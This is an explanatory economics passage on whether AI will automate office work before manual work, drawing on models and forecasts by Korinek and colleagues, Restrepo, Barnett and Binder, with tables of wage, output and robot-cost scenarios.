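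Dorsey's explanation is still plausible. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may do little for years and then adopt several tools and reorganise at once. A sudden 40 percent cut could reflect such a reorganisation, or the company could be correcting earlier over-hiring. Block's later output and hiring would help to show which, because if AI had replaced the workers, the company should be able to keep up its output without rehiring for the same roles or sending the work to contractors.

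## How would automating office work change what is automated next?

When companies replace office staff with AI, office pay falls relative to manual pay, because employers need fewer office workers but still need builders, cooks and carers. Companies then save less by automating the remaining office work and more by using robots for manual work. So the order of automation depends partly on what firms have already automated, and a ranking based on today's wages can go out of date.

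### A model with two groups of jobs

Korinek and colleagues model this process up to 2030. They divide American workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62.4 percent, and those in all other occupations, such as building and electrical work. In their model, AI can affect only the cognitive group.

Tasks in the model complement each other. If one kind of task becomes 10 percent cheaper than the rest, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it. Cheaper architects' drawings, for example, don't reduce the number of bricklayers a house needs. When AI makes office work cheap, spending therefore shifts towards the work that AI can't do. For the other occupations,

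growth in employment = growth in output per worker − 0.5 × growth in pay

where every change is in logarithms and relative to a world without AI.

Workers can't move freely between the groups. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switches from one group to the other. In the model, an unemployed office worker's search for other work is only 17 percent as effective as a search for another office job. Korinek and colleagues cut that figure to 8 and 4 percent in their more dramatic scenarios, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that don't exist yet.

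All the scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026: AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it for a tenth of that work. By 2030 they differ widely:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
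| New office tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Total output, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive pay, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Pay for non-cognitive work rises relative to pay for cognitive work by less than 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 6 percent in the substantial one and about 51 percent in the extreme one. Only the extreme scenario changes relative pay enough to matter much for the order of automation.

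In that scenario, roughly 13 of every 100 workers lose a cognitive job. About five of them find jobs in the other occupations, and the remaining eight are unemployed. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

The size of the pay gap depends on how quickly office pay can fall. Korinek and colleagues assume that it closes half the distance to its market level each year, and they also ran the extreme scenario with faster and slower adjustment:

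| Adjustment of office pay | Cognitive pay | Other pay | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2% | +70.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the gap in one year | −11.5% | +33.6% | 17.9% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | +21.1% | 24.0% |

If employers are slow to cut office workers' pay, some of those workers lose their jobs instead, and automating the work of those who remain stays as attractive as before. Automating office work therefore makes further office automation much less attractive only if pay falls quickly. Other workers' pay rises by at least a fifth in all three cases, so robots become more attractive in each.

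### How much would the change in pay matter?

The clerk costs $25 an hour, and the task's break-even wage is $18.75. If pay for this work falls by 11.5 percent, to about $22, automation still saves money, but the yearly saving drops from $25,000 to $13,500. The same percentage cut in pay for the analyst who costs $75 an hour reduces the saving from $225,000 to about $190,000. Because the other costs stay the same, a general fall in office pay does most to protect the work that was barely worth automating, which is often the worst paid.

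Automating office work probably wouldn't return much work to people. Under the threshold rule, a firm gives a task back to people only when the price of machines has risen relative to wages by more than AI's advantage on that task. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of an average task by 55 percent, so machines would have to become more than twice as expensive relative to wages, but they become only about 31 percent more expensive. If office pay could fall immediately, the price of machines relative to wages would roughly double, and some tasks on which AI has a smaller advantage would probably go back to people.

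For manual work, a worker who costs $22 an hour is cheaper than the $50,000 robot, which at half human speed costs $25.33 for the same amount of work, so the firm keeps the worker. If pay rises 34 percent, the worker costs about $29.40 an hour and the robot becomes cheaper.

But nearly half of the robot's cost goes to paying its human supervisor. If the supervisor's pay also rises by 34 percent, the robot costs about $29.40 too, and its advantage disappears. If supervising counts as office work and its pay falls, the robot's cost drops to about $24. So higher manual pay makes robots much more competitive if their supervisors come from office jobs, or if software does the supervising.

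Which office workers lose their jobs first also affects pay in manual work. Korinek and colleagues report that 28 percent of unemployed sales and office staff who find work leave cognitive occupations, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals. If AI displaces clerks first, many of them will probably compete for manual and care jobs and hold down pay there, which would reduce the savings from using robots instead. Displaced lawyers would have less effect on pay in those jobs.

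### What the model can't show

Korinek and colleagues' model assumes that office work is automated first, so it can't confirm that order. It leaves out advances in robotics, and they give this omission as the main reason the model stops at 2030. Manual pay rises in every scenario partly because no machine in the model can take over more manual work.

The two groups are also very broad. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, so it can't show whether clerks or lawyers lose work first. The cognitive group includes healthcare practitioners and sales staff, so surgeons and shop assistants count as exposed even though much of their work is physical.

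Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out that the model also leaves out recessions and the possibility that job losses weaken spending and cause further layoffs elsewhere. For example, a laid-off accountant eats out less, which reduces demand for cooks and waiters. If this effect were large, pay for manual and service work might not rise. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading, though the model's scenarios barely diverge before 2028.

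### Work that isn't worth the computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes a cost-benefit argument for a different order. He imagines an economy with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do any human work with enough computing power. Computing power is still limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. A firm automates a kind of work only if

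hourly wage ÷ computing needed to replace an hour of work > price of computing

Here are three jobs with invented figures, measuring computing in hours of use of an AI chip:

| Work | Hourly wage | Chip-hours to replace one hour | Wage saved per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $25 | 2 | $12.50 |
| Legal advice | $150 | 50 | $3.00 |
| Hotel reception | $18 | 20 | $0.90 |

If a chip-hour costs $5, only bookkeeping is worth automating, even though legal advice pays six times as much. At $2, legal advice is worth automating too. A receptionist's job isn't worth automating until the price falls below 90 cents, even though a machine could already do it. Higher pay makes a job more attractive to automate, but a large need for computing can outweigh that benefit.

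The value of computing's other uses keeps its price up. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if it can stay at its present level while the economy grows, without its price soaring. His examples are crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

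He shows that machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, although people may keep working on some of them too. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would eventually be worth moving some computing to it. Supplementary work causes no such shortage, so some of it may be left to people indefinitely.

This order doesn't follow the division between office and manual work. In Restrepo's account, machines eventually do all the work in energy, logistics and construction, which are largely physical, while some judges and novelists keep their jobs. He counts robots as part of computing power.

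Customer support and design, which Restrepo offers only as illustrations, are odd examples because companies have already tried to automate them. The theory allows for this, since machines also take over supplementary work that needs little computing, such as answering a routine question about a bill. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the result more strongly than the paper does. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. If all work turned out to be a bottleneck, machines would take part in all of it.

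### When does cost set the order?

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy. If computing is scarce, cost sets the order, so firms automate each worker's tasks from the least to the most computing-intensive, and pay changes gradually. If computing is plentiful but methods for automating tasks are missing, technical progress sets the order. Firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how, and pay can jump.

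Producing office documents currently seems closer to the second path. In OpenAI's GDPval test, running the AI cost a tiny fraction of a professional's pay, so the cost of computing was hardly the obstacle. Long agent projects are closer to the first path, because the computing for one can cost more than hiring a cheap freelancer.

On the second path, workers whose tasks machines can't do yet can earn large temporary pay premiums, much like the 34 percent rise in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Once machines can do all their tasks, their pay falls to the cost of the computing that would replace them.

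Lichtenberg compares this with the building trades in 2026. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit. But the extra pay comes from a rush to build data centres, and perhaps from a different mix of skills, so it isn't evidence that automating offices has made manual workers scarce.

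### How much would automating remote work add?

The value of automating manual work next depends on how much the economy needs it once office work is cheap. To estimate this for Epoch AI in 2025, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in the Labor Department's database. He found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely, with only a computer and an internet connection. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations, so automating remote work would leave people something to do in most jobs.

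He then used a standard formula for output:

output = [0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R and N are the amounts of remote and in-person work, relative to today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Barnett assumed that AI multiplies remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs. He concluded that output would double if σ is 0.5, his pessimistic value, and grow more than tenfold if σ is 10, his optimistic one.

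With 100 times as much remote work, the formula gives:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with today | 1.9 times | 31 times |
| Pay for in-person work, compared with today | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |

The lower row isn't in Barnett's analysis, but it follows from his formula if workers earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output. In-person pay rises most where output grows least, because in-person work is then what limits output. The bottlenecks that people usually cite against forecasts of rapid growth would therefore also create the strongest incentive to build robots.

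With σ at 0.5, more AI adds little output beyond a certain point. If no displaced workers moved to other jobs, output could never exceed about 1.5 times today's level, however much remote work AI did. Output reaches 1.9 times today's level mostly because people change jobs, which Korinek and colleagues expect to happen slowly.

Barnett thinks the high value is more likely, mainly because output fell only about 9 percent when roughly a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020. That is weak evidence for a change this large. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, and government spending supported the economy. The shift also shows that people could do some of their usual work from home, not that a hundred times as much remote work could replace a plumber. An elasticity estimated from this shift may be far too high once cheap remote work has replaced everything it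 easily can.

### Would office AI speed up robots?

Higher pay for manual work increases the benefit of automating it, and cheaper cognitive work may also lower the cost. At 90 percent of human speed, the $50,000 robot costs $14.07 to do what a person does in an hour. That would fall to $7.41 if AI supervised the robot at negligible cost. AI could also write the robots' software and design their parts, much of which is office work.

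Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, takes this furthest in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machines, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks the hardware has been good enough for decades and that robots lacked a cheap operator. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s.

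He calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes that it works as fast as a person and needs no supervision or repairs, which is far from true of today's robots.

Binder used official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. Today, the supply of workers limits how many new factories are worth building, so the economy consumes about four-fifths of its output. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into more factories, and physical output would double about once a year. Doubling would take less than two years even with construction delays, and 20 months if half the output went to consumers.

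The start would be slower, because there are few robots and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would compete for builders and machinery, and more people might work in factories. Manual workers could do well for several years because firms would be preparing to replace them.

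His argument has weak points. It is partly true by definition, because it counts real-time control as part of AGI. Today's systems write excellent software, but robots still fail at many household chores. The tables also show what industries buy from each other, not whether a machine can do the work.

Binder accepts that some tasks might be hard to automate, but thinks this would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That assumes all of those workers can do the remaining task. If only a fifth of them could, output would grow less than fivefold. The last tasks might well include repairing machinery in awkward places, which an office worker couldn't learn quickly.

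Korinek and colleagues expect much less from AI research by 2030. Their model assumes that research still depends on physical tasks, such as running experiments. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. But they leave out the possibility that research finds new ways to automate work, which is how it would speed up robotics. They call their estimate a likely lower bound.

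Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out, which is a weaker claim than saying it will happen. On regulation, Binder argues that a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that didn't. Competition could weaken such bans, but countries have kept strict rules in other profitable industries. A ten-year delay would also matter a great deal to the people doing the work.

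### How long might the gap last?

In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) expects cognitive labour to lose value first and self-replicating robots to devalue physical labour "soon" afterwards, but he gives no dates. Binder thinks AGI could arrive in 2030 or in 2050, with robots following within a few years.

Experts expect office work to be automated later than AI companies expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel estimated when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

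The American public may expect faster progress, though it was asked different questions. In an August 2026 survey of 10,980 adults by Korinek and colleagues, 52 percent thought that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business without employees as well as a skilled professional.

The panel's dates are for when AI will be able to do even the hardest non-physical occupation, which could be decades after it can do most of the others. They don't show when AI will do most clerical work, or when employers will use it for that. But they suggest that the automation of office work and manual work will overlap. Driverless taxis and sewing robots are already at work, and a further 20 years would give robots time to take over many manual jobs before AI outperformed the best lawyers and managers.
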